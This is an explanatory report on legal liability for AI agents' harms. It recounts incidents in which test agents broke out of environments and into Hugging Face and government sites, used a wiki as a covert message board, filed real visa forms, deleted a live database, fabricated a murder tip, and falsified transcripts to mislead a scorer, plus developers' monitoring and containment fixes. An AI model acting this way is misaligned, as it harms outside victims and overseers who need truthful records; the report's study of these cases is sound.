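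The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found similar behaviour in tests where it had deliberately given models internet access. KEYT reports that in 10 runs across 122 cybersecurity challenges, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Most of these runs used Mythos 5, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, an agent tried to get human reviewers to approve malicious code.

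### Government websites and a false murder tip

More cases involving OpenAI emerged in September. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reported that agents had used the site as a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Two days later, Nolan published *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). On 26 September, in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, Moon (2026) reported that agents had targeted websites at the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education during testing.

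Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these cases, agents ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, worked around restrictions on data, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the break-ins and their real-world impact minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but did not publicly name the organisations.

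Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, after the practice pages they were meant to use failed to load. The number comes from a small news site and is less certain than the event itself. If the dates are right, about five months passed between the first applications and the public disclosure.

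The false murder tip involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July one of those pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police ask the public for information about unsolved killings. The model made up an eyewitness account of a real homicide and submitted it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports the instruction that should have prevented this. Like the rule about git commands at PocketOS, the instruction did not clearly cover what the agent did, since submitting a false statement does not destroy anything.

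No detective followed the tip. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report. If the police had taken it seriously, they could have wasted an investigator's time or questioned an innocent person.

### How long outsiders waited

The table gives the dates in 2026 for the cases with the fullest record.

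| Case | Agents acted | Company made the connection | Company told the victim | Company told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three disclosed break-ins | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of the three | 30 July |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Most of the delay in reporting came before the companies knew what their agents had done. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) covers the authorities' complaint that Anthropic took two months to report the tip. The delay was actually almost twelve weeks, but Anthropic knew about the tip for only the last nine days, which is still a long time to leave a false statement in a murder file.

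The victims could do little to shorten the wait. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, and the police had not noticed the tip. Hugging Face detected its intruder but could not identify it. At PocketOS, by contrast, Crane could ask the agent that had deleted the database what it had done. An outsider usually depends on the developer to search its records and admit what its agent did.

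Those records may not always be reliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts to mislead the automated scorer. All the falsifications they saw were small, and the agents' reasoning showed no intent to deceive humans. But Anthropic found its own cases by reading transcripts, and that method will work less well if agents get better at altering them.

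### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym test on 20 July and initially cut off all outgoing network access from the research environment. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. Its longer-term plan includes several independent layers of containment, automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning and a central team for responding to incidents. OpenAI also helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to OpenAI's models for cyber defence.

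Anthropic also paused cyber tests of unreleased models and some of the riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. Before restarting the tests, it installed a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who work with unreleased models that have reduced cyber safeguards must now keep them off the internet by default and check that every task has a solution. They should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence is useless if it is false. After the October cases, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It is also changing how it trains its models.

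An experiment by Anthropic suggests that flawed training exercises can make a model more likely to attack other systems. Researchers trained a large model on 80 real training exercises in which it could earn a high score by cheating. In simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several models that Anthropic had released, misbehaved less. The experiment used simulated systems, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its released models behave better. But the results point to a plausible cause of the incidents that customers could not have fixed. In April, Anthropic had found problems in more than 10% of the exercises it was then using, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty ones.

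Both companies chose these measures themselves and can relax them, which is one reason that some legislators want to make similar steps compulsory.

### How these cases differ from customers' mishaps

After the PocketOS deletion, the operator blamed the tool builder and the cloud host, and the cloud host blamed the customer's agent. OpenAI and Anthropic had no customer to blame, because they had trained the models, decided to test them with safeguards off, written the instructions and run the agents themselves. Other companies contributed. Irregular's test environment was open to the internet when it should have been closed, and OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in another firm's software. But the developers chose those suppliers, and Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

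In the British institute's tests, a government body was the operator, and Anthropic and OpenAI only made the models. The operator and the model maker can therefore be different parties even in testing, and anyone harmed in those 10 runs would again have had two parties to pursue.

These victims also had less control over the risk than Grigorev, who could have kept better backups or refused to let an agent run commands. The Philadelphia police had no agent to configure, and they could not reasonably close a public tip line to guard against an AI company testing a model on it. Some victims did have weak passwords or flawed software, which made the break-ins easier, but they had not agreed to take part in a test. Most victims also had no contract with the developer. Hugging Face is a partial exception because OpenAI was one of its customers, though nothing suggests that their agreement covered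 an event like this.

The hacking cases are weaker evidence about the products that businesses buy. Both companies say the safeguards on their released models would have blocked or flagged the hacking. The tests had also asked the models to hack something, whereas nobody had asked the agent at PocketOS to delete anything. The false tip is harder to discount because it came from a model already on sale, during a task unrelated to hacking, and a filter for cyberattacks might not catch a made-up witness statement.

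The measured damage was small in every case. The largest known losses were some internal data and four code repositories at Hugging Face, and several hundred rows in the database that Opus 4.7 reached. The developers made many of these assessments themselves, although Hugging Face examined its own systems. The figures also exclude cleanup. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and keep staff working around the clock, and its disclosure does not include the cost of that work. The agents had also gained administrator-level control of a group of Hugging Face's servers, which they could have used to do far more damage.

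## When is the operator liable?

Customers who lose money because of a business's AI agent will usually claim against that business first, because their contract is with it. The operator also chose the agent, gave it credentials and normally holds the records of what it did. Law that predates AI agents already answers much of the question of operators' liability for harm to consumers, although PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes liability for such harm as wide open.

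### Contracts that an agent makes

In the United States, the starting point is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for states to adopt. Every state except New York has done so, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Proskauer. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a message without a person's review, which describes today's AI agents well.

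Suppose the kettle shop uses another agent to buy stock, and it orders kettles from a wholesaler whose computer accepts the order. Under the Act, the two programs can form a contract even if nobody at either company knew about it. A contract normally requires intention, and the drafters explain in their official comments that the intention comes from programming and using the machine. They also treat the order as the shop's own act, as if an employee had typed the shop's name on it.

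This protects the wholesaler, which cannot see what the shop told its agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), a paper on applying the law of human representatives to software, explains that under the opposite rule, businesses could keep their agents' profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, so nobody could rely on an agent.

The Act also has a rule on correcting errors, but it mainly helps people who deal with a business's agent. Suppose a customer ordering a kettle types 10 instead of 1, and the shop's agent offers no chance to check the order. The customer can cancel if they promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and have not used or benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions, but it can avoid such disputes by adding a confirmation screen.

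If the shop's own agent orders 1,000 kettles instead of 100, the customer's right to cancel does not apply, because the drafters limited it to human error. The shop may still get out of the order if both companies had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only the wholesaler failed to follow it. Otherwise the outcome depends on their contract and the general law of mistake, under which relief is more likely if the other side had reason to know of the error. If the shop usually buys 100 kettles, an order for 1,000 may or may not be unusual enough to give the wholesaler reason to know.

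The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but foresaw software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically" and left courts free to take that into account. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort liability for agents, suggests one limit on users' liability. In its example, an agent asked to arrange speaking opportunities or meetings commits its user to a five-figure sum. The paper compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose methods the client does not control, and argues that a general request should not authorise so large a commitment. Liability could instead fall on whichever developer, tool provider or deployer let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. This reasoning suits an individual using a finished product better than a business, which often sets the caps itself.

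### What an agent tells customers

A business can also be liable for false information its system gives customers. The Air Canada chatbot dispute mentioned earlier led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. The chatbot only gave advice, but the tribunal's reasoning would also cover statements by an agent.

Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had said passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page that stated the opposite policy, but Moffatt did not open the page, according to the law firm Lerners. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt claimed C$880, the difference between the two fares, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air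 Canada's remarkable denial of liability*.

The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this, holding that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

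Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, as Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* explains. An operator that produced clear terms might do better. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that this was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that the chatbot may not have used AI. The result is still unsurprising, since a business that published the same false policy on an ordinary web page would have been easy to hold liable long before chatbots existed. But McMillan traces the airline's duty to its commercial relationship with Moffatt, so the decision gives little help to a stranger such as the courier who lost a day's work.

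### Careless access and supervision

Strangers harmed by an AI agent usually have to show that its operator was negligent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes two kinds of negligence that courts already recognise when people use human agents. Negligent hiring means choosing someone who was likely to cause harm and putting them in a position to do it. Negligent supervision means failing to train or oversee them. The equivalents for an AI agent would include picking a product unsuited to the job, giving it access it does not need and letting it run for hours without anyone checking it.

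In a training company's blog post, *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Bas Hennis (2026) gives the example of a sales team that lets an agent edit customer records and asks it to merge the duplicates. The agent merges two records that are not duplicates, and one customer's history disappears. Hennis holds the developer responsible for any fault in the merging logic, and the team responsible for giving the agent access without a review step and for using an untested instruction.

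*Acting with AI* treats the agent's log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls and results, as the main evidence in such disputes. A complete log could help an operator prove that it set a sensible limit and the agent bypassed it, but it could also show that staff had ignored a week of warnings.

It is harder to say how much care the law requires. Hennis explains that the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agent that restocks kettles is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Singaporean and Australian guidance on agents is voluntary, but a claimant could cite it as evidence of what a careful business does. Each widely reported deletion also makes it harder for the next operator to argue that nobody could have foreseen one.

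Still, a negligence claim can fail even when the agent's mistake was obvious. The claimant has to prove that a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm, and the economic loss rule blocks many claims for purely financial loss. An operator that took every reasonable precaution is not liable in negligence.

### Why an agent is not legally an employee

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer has to pay for harm caused by wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them well. For example, it has to pay if a delivery driver breaches the duty to take care on the road and hits a pedestrian. Software has no legal duties to breach, so it cannot commit a wrong for which its operator would be vicariously liable.

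A related obstacle, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that the law of agency strictly speaking does not apply to language models. That law governs people who act for others, and a model has no legal personality and cannot consent to act on anyone's behalf. But the work also points out that the facts look much like agency, because the deployer configured the system, gave it credentials and presented it to the public as its own.

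*Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way around the obstacle, based on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law. Under the Restatement, a principal (the person an agent acts for) is liable for wrongs that the agent commits within its actual authority or that the principal later approves. The paper suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, and a higher standard for agents built for a particular field than for general-purpose agents used in that field. A court could treat an AI agent's action as a wrong if it would have been careless for a person to do the same thing.

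That human standard could be too harsh for some tasks and too lenient for others, because agents make some mistakes that no competent person would make and avoid others that people make constantly. It could also make a small business pay for a flaw in a model it cannot retrain. *Governing AI Agents* cites the legal scholar Buiten, who argues that developers and users should share liability because neither fully controls an autonomous system.

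Courts would also have to decide which actions count as part of the job. An employer is not usually liable for what lawyers call a frolic, in which an employee abandons the work for private purposes. An AI agent has no private purposes, but it can drift from its task. *Acting with AI* argues that the comparison to a frolic should be reserved for extreme cases, and that an unauthorised or harmful action does not by itself mean the agent has taken on a new objective. By that reasoning, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was still doing its job, because it was trying to fix a login problem that blocked its task.

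The change would matter most to people harmed by the agents of careful operators. In most published mishaps at businesses, somebody had left out an obvious precaution, and a victim could base an ordinary negligence claim on that.

### Purchases by a consumer's own agent

Someone who lets an agent shop for them is an operator too, and US payment law gives them little protection from the agent's mistakes. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts, a transfer is unauthorised only if another person started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. According to the official commentary, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable even if that person spends more than agreed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. A bank could argue that a shopper who gives an agent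 a bank login is in the same position.

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But the limit does not apply if the person or agent using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the cardholder gave permission. OpenAI's agent had no actual authority to buy eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, but a bank could argue that he gave it apparent authority by logging it in to an account with a saved card.

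Both regulations refer to use by another person, and software is not a person. If the agent is only a tool, the shopper made the purchase. The shopper might argue that the other person is the company running the agent on its servers, but would then have to explain why giving that company's product a login was not permission. A shopper whose agent was hijacked has a better argument, because the hijacker had no permission.

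Card networks have their own dispute rules. Visa's categories are fraud, authorisation problems, processing errors and consumer disputes, such as complaints about goods that never arrived. A correctly delivered order that the buyer's agent placed by mistake does not fit easily into any of them. Apart from American Express customers, who have the protection mentioned earlier, shoppers may have to rely on the shop's returns policy or a refund from the agent's maker.

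Better records, such as those kept under Google's payment protocol, would solve only part of the problem. If banks treat agents like the relative in Regulation E's commentary, a payment still counts as authorised even when records prove that the agent exceeded its instructions, and the shopper has to pay.

### Can a company blame the agent?

In California, a company can no longer argue, as Air Canada did, that its AI system is responsible for its own actions. AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the claimant's alleged harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no example of a defendant winning with that argument, so legislators were ruling it out as a precaution.

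TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. Senators amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*. The final text lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The kettle shop could not blame the agent alone for the 900 refunds but could argue that the tool builder should have made the agent pause.

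The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it did not make a claimant's case easier to prove. The bill also leaves the problem with vicarious liability unsolved, because it removes an excuse without creating a duty that someone could have broken.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, takes a similar view of agents. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes him as saying at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson said audit trails from systems that had supposedly escaped human control showed that the systems were following instructions. He opposed new laws for now and preferred to use the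 FTC's existing powers. Within days, news reports confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR.

Ferguson's account of the audit trails does not fit the best-documented cases. Nobody told PocketOS's agent to delete anything, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face. But his legal conclusion does not depend on that account. The drafters of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act likewise reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, wanted or not.

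Brinsa (2026) stresses in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the remarks are not law, and no rule, statute or court decision backs them. They also do not necessarily shift liability to model makers. In 2024 Ferguson dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, arguing that a provider is not liable merely because customers might misuse its product. Hennis reads his position as suggesting that liability falls on whoever gave the instruction, which inside a business is often its own staff.

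Treating agents as tools works less well for laws that require intent. According to Zweifel-Keegan, law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the main US hacking statute covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer. A company whose agent breaks into a system on its own initiative may lack that intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts warn that US law may not cover rogue agents.

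### Who pays for a wiped database?

When an agent deletes a software company's database, the company's customers have the most direct claim. They paid for a working service, and in common-law countries a business that breaks a contract is generally liable even if it was careful. The company cannot excuse itself by blaming the agent or its cloud host. Its contract may still limit what it pays, for example by capping compensation at a few months' fees or excluding lost profits. If the database held personal data, EU law treats the accidental loss as a breach, even if nobody stole it, and can require the company to report it.

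In a case like PocketOS, a car rental firm could claim from the software company for the lost service and perhaps for the cost of rebuilding its bookings. A driver whose booking disappeared would claim from the rental firm, which had promised the car. The economic loss rule would make it hard for the driver to sue the software company in tort over the lost booking.

The software company must bear its own losses, such as staff time and departing customers, unless a supplier owed it a duty. Because these losses are mostly financial, the economic loss rule usually prevents a tort claim, and courts expect businesses to have divided such risks in their contracts. The company therefore has to show that a supplier broke a specific promise, such as a promise to keep separate backups or to ask before running destructive commands. Even then, the supplier may argue that the company left a powerful key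 where the agent could find it. Suppliers' terms also commonly exclude or cap such claims, so an operator may have to compensate its customers and be unable to recover the money from anyone else.

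## When is the model maker liable?

An operator that has had to compensate its customers may try to recover the money from the company that trained the model. Senior US officials favour such claims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable "for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc). But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) finds few precedents on who pays for damage caused by a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. Claimants therefore have to use older law on contracts, negligence, defective products and hacking, much of which protects model makers, especially against claims by their own customers.

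### What the contract leaves to claim

A business that buys access to a model directly from its maker accepts the maker's terms. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic disclaimed most warranties, excluded indirect losses and capped most other liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. If the kettle shop had paid $200 a month on those terms, it could have recovered at most $2,400 of the $45,000 that its agent refunded by mistake.

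Both companies also offered an *indemnity*, a promise to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the customer, but it mainly applied to claims about copyright and other intellectual property. If a shop's agent had cancelled orders and the buyers had brought claims, the shop would have had to pay them itself.

Suppliers defend such liability limits by arguing that they charge little for each use, cannot see what the customer connects to the model, and could face thousands of claims at once over a single fault. Courts usually enforce these limits between businesses, but often not if the supplier committed fraud. The AI LEAD Act, a US bill, would void terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

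A customer has a better chance if the supplier broke a specific promise. Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Rescues Cyber Insurers' Subrogation Claims* (2026) covers a case against Blackbaud, a software supplier that suffered a data breach. Insurers reimbursed Blackbaud's customers for the cost of dealing with the breach, then sued in the customers' place, alleging that Blackbaud had broken several promises about security. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claims proceed, but Blackbaud can still ask the trial court to remove losses that its agreements capped or excluded.

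Many operators have no contract with the model maker because they use the model through another company's product, as PocketOS did through Cursor. The maker's liability cap may not bind them, but they also have no promise from the maker to enforce, so they have to sue in tort, where the economic loss rule applies.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike is a large test of whether a customer can sue a software supplier for more than their contract allows. Delta claims it lost more than $500 million because a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled its computers in July 2024. The companies' contract caps liability and excludes "indirect, incidental, punitive, or consequential damages of any kind" (quoted from CrowdStrike's response in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*).

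In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of a Georgia state court let Delta pursue two claims that could make CrowdStrike liable beyond the terms of their contract. The first is gross negligence, which means failing to take even slight care. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike hardly tested the update and sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages. The second is computer trespass, because Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates and CrowdStrike therefore had no permission to install this one.

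News reports disagreed about who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) emphasised the surviving claims, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stressed the likely limit on damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any remaining damages in the single-digit millions, or less than 2% of Delta's claim. The judge was also not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule, because two sophisticated companies could have agreed not to apply it.

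The ruling doesn't show that Delta will win, because at this stage a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim only if it is certain to fail. Delta had also withdrawn its product liability claim, so the judge did not have to decide whether the software was a defective product. In mid-2026 CrowdStrike still listed the suit under *Commitments and Contingencies* in its disclosures to investors.

An operator could use both of Delta's arguments against a model maker. If the maker switched all its customers to an untested version overnight, that would closely resemble CrowdStrike's update. An operator that had told an agent to stay out of a live system might argue, as Delta does, that the supplier's software entered it without permission. But it would be hard to call most published agent mishaps gross negligence, because they involved a single bad decision by a model that its maker had tested and that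 other customers were using without trouble.

### Does deleted data count as damaged property?

The economic loss rule is mainly meant to stop people from using tort law to escape a contract they made, and to limit how far liability spreads from one mistake. When the PocketOS database disappeared, rental firms lost bookings, and some drivers may have missed meetings or paid for taxis. Without a limit, all of them could sue every company whose error contributed.

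The rule has exceptions for personal injury, property damage, fraud and negligent misrepresentation, according to White and Williams' *Economic Loss Doctrine Limits Recovery in Illinois Cyberattack Litigation*. In the case the article describes, an insurer sued the software supplier CDK after a cyberattack, and the court dismissed the negligence claims but let the contract claim proceed.

For agent mishaps, the exception for property damage matters most, but how it applies to data is unsettled. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026) reports a February 2026 ruling in favour of Calvary Design Team, a company targeted by criminals who deleted its cloud data and held it for ransom. Calvary paid $4 million to get the data back, according to Hinckley Allen's *Co. hit by ransomware attack can sue IT firms for negligence*, and sued its storage supplier, Wasabi, and a consultant, Winslow.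 A Massachusetts judge held that a company's complete loss of its data is property damage, even if the loss is temporary, so Calvary could sue for negligence.

The judge distinguished this from an ordinary data breach, in which the owner still has the data after somebody copies it. Victims of ordinary breaches often lose in court. In February 2026, for example, an Oregon appeals court rejected negligence claims over stolen health records because the patients' losses were purely economic (Mealey's, *Oregon Appeals Panel Affirms Trial Court's Dismissal Of Health Data Breach Case*, 2026).

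Courts disagree about whether deleting data is property damage. Mentis Sciences, a company in New Hampshire, sued its IT contractor for the cost of recreating lost data and for the resulting loss of business. In an opinion by Justice Donovan (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that the economic loss rule barred the negligence claim and that the contract excluded the losses. Neither this decision nor the Calvary ruling binds courts in other states, but this one has more authority in New Hampshire than Calvary has in Massachusetts, because it came from the state's highest court, whereas a trial judge issued the Calvary ruling before hearing any evidence.

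ProgramBusiness' *US District Court Upholds Insurance Claim Following Cyber Attack* describes an insurance dispute that raised a similar question. An insurer refused to pay for a business's damaged computer system, partly because it considered the lost data intangible, and the court sided with the business. The ruling supports Calvary's reasoning, but the court was interpreting the words of a policy and did not decide what a careless supplier owes.

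If other courts follow the Calvary ruling, it would help PocketOS more than Hugging Face, because PocketOS lost all its live data for about two days, much as Calvary had lost its data until it paid. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents mostly copied what they found and left the originals in place. Any valid limit on damages in its suppliers' contracts would probably still apply to PocketOS. The Massachusetts judge noted that Winslow's contract excluded damages for loss of data, which "seriously restricts" what Calvary can recover from Winslow.

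### Is a model a product?

A company that sells a defective product can be strictly liable for the harm the product causes. US courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical goods and not to services, and an AI model that customers use over the internet has features of both.

The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida considered a chatbot app that had allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court allowed a product liability claim to proceed. It treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claim concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

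That distinction could make it easier to sue over agents than over chatbots. An agent's command to delete a storage volume expresses no opinion, so the agent's maker would struggle to argue that the case is about speech. But *Garcia* was about a finished app, while most model makers supply tool builders with something closer to a component. Under US law, a component's maker is generally liable if the component itself was defective or if the maker played a substantial part in fitting it into the final product. It would be easier to show that Anthropic played such a part in its own agent, Claude Code, than in Cursor's.

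Since *Garcia*, many more claimants have argued that chatbots are defective products. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit against OpenAI over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, aged 23. A later suit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges strict liability for defective design and failure to warn or, alternatively, negligence. A California state court is handling some of these cases together, according to Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

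These suits mainly concern harm to people's health and lives, so the economic loss rule is not a serious obstacle to them. It would be a serious obstacle for most operators, because strict product liability usually covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself, but not purely financial loss. A ruling that a model is a product would therefore help the owner of a deleted database only if the court also accepted that data is property.

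Law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. He expects that claimants will have to show that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

### Proving that the model was at fault

Whichever claim the victim chooses, they have to identify something wrong with the model or with how its maker developed it. An engineer can point to a crack in a car's brake pipe, but a model that deletes a database may have no broken part and may have handled thousands of similar tasks correctly. UIC Law Library notes a debate over whether to judge defects by average performance, inherent risk or the user's degree of control. Claude Opus 4.6 might do well on average performance despite what it did at PocketOS, but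 its maker would find it harder to defend how the model handled the risk of an irreversible command.

In many states, a claimant who alleges a defective design must show that a safer alternative was feasible. One way to show this would be to give several models the same task, credentials and obstacle. If most of them stopped to ask before deleting anything, the claimant could argue that the maker should have trained its model to do the same. The maker could answer that the results vary from run to run, or that a rival's more cautious model fails at other useful tasks. The claimant might also need to test a version of the model that the maker no longer offers.

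Some cases may not need this much technical evidence. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. Deleting a live database that nobody had mentioned is a similar mistake. But the comparison is weaker when several companies built the agent. The company behind a self-driving car usually controls its sensors, software and brakes, whereas Anthropic controlled neither the token that PocketOS had left in a file nor Cursor's approval settings.

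The claimant doesn't have to prove that the model was the only cause. In the Blackbaud case, New York law required only that the supplier's breach be a "substantial factor" in the damage, and many states use a similar test in negligence cases. A model maker may argue that somebody else's later mistake breaks the chain between its own error and the harm. In the Calvary case, the suppliers made this argument about the criminals' attack, but the judge wanted evidence on whether the attack was foreseeable. Businesses often leave powerful keys in files, and since the PocketOS deletion no maker can easily say it didn't expect this.

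Still, a court that holds the maker partly responsible will often divide the damages. Most US states reduce an award by the claimant's share of the fault, and many give nothing to a claimant who was mostly to blame. Grigorev would probably recover little or nothing, since he overruled the agent's good advice and approved the destructive command.

Model makers' own publications could also become evidence. For example, a claimant could use Anthropic's September 2026 account of its models' recurring problems to show that the company knew of a danger. Anthropic could reply that publishing the account had warned customers. That reply would have some force against an operator, but very little against a stranger who had no reason to read Anthropic's reports.

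### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes several of these obstacles for some victims. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet. It also covers components, so a model maker can be liable for a defective model inside another company's agent.

The directive imposes strict liability, which a company cannot limit by contract. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this was likely. Another company's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the maker owes the victim, although the maker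 may seek a share from that company. A component's maker can escape liability by showing that the fault lay in the design of the finished product. Model makers are likely to use that defence to blame the tool builder when an agent causes harm.

However, the directive covers few of the losses that agents have caused so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only professionally. PocketOS could not have claimed for its database even if the loss had happened in the EU. The owner of a wiped home folder might be able to claim for family photographs but not for work files, and a law professor could not claim for lecture notes. Someone whose agent bought unwanted eggs could not claim under the directive because the loss is purely financial.

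Businesses in the EU have to rely on their contracts and on national law, which varies. German law, for example, restricts claims for financial loss, while French law has no general bar on them. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that somebody's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms* describes it as allowing suits over the faults or omissions of AI developers, providers and users. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so the EU has no common rule to help businesses prove fault.

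### When an agent breaks in and nobody meant it to

A company that hacks a competitor can face criminal charges and a claim for damages. The main US hacking statute applies only to intentional access, partly to avoid criminalizing people who click the wrong link. Law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted by Stanciuc, warned that current law might hold nobody responsible when an AI agent does something a person could be prosecuted for.

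This gap affects hacking law more than ordinary negligence, because a stranger suing for negligence has to prove carelessness, not intent. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care when it restarted its tests in July despite earlier warnings. But if the agents copied data without destroying it, the economic loss rule could block part of that claim. Hacking statutes are valuable to victims partly because they can cover losses such as the cost of investigating a break-in. Laws against false police reports have a similar gap, because they usually punish people who know that a report is false. Nobody at Anthropic knew that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted one.

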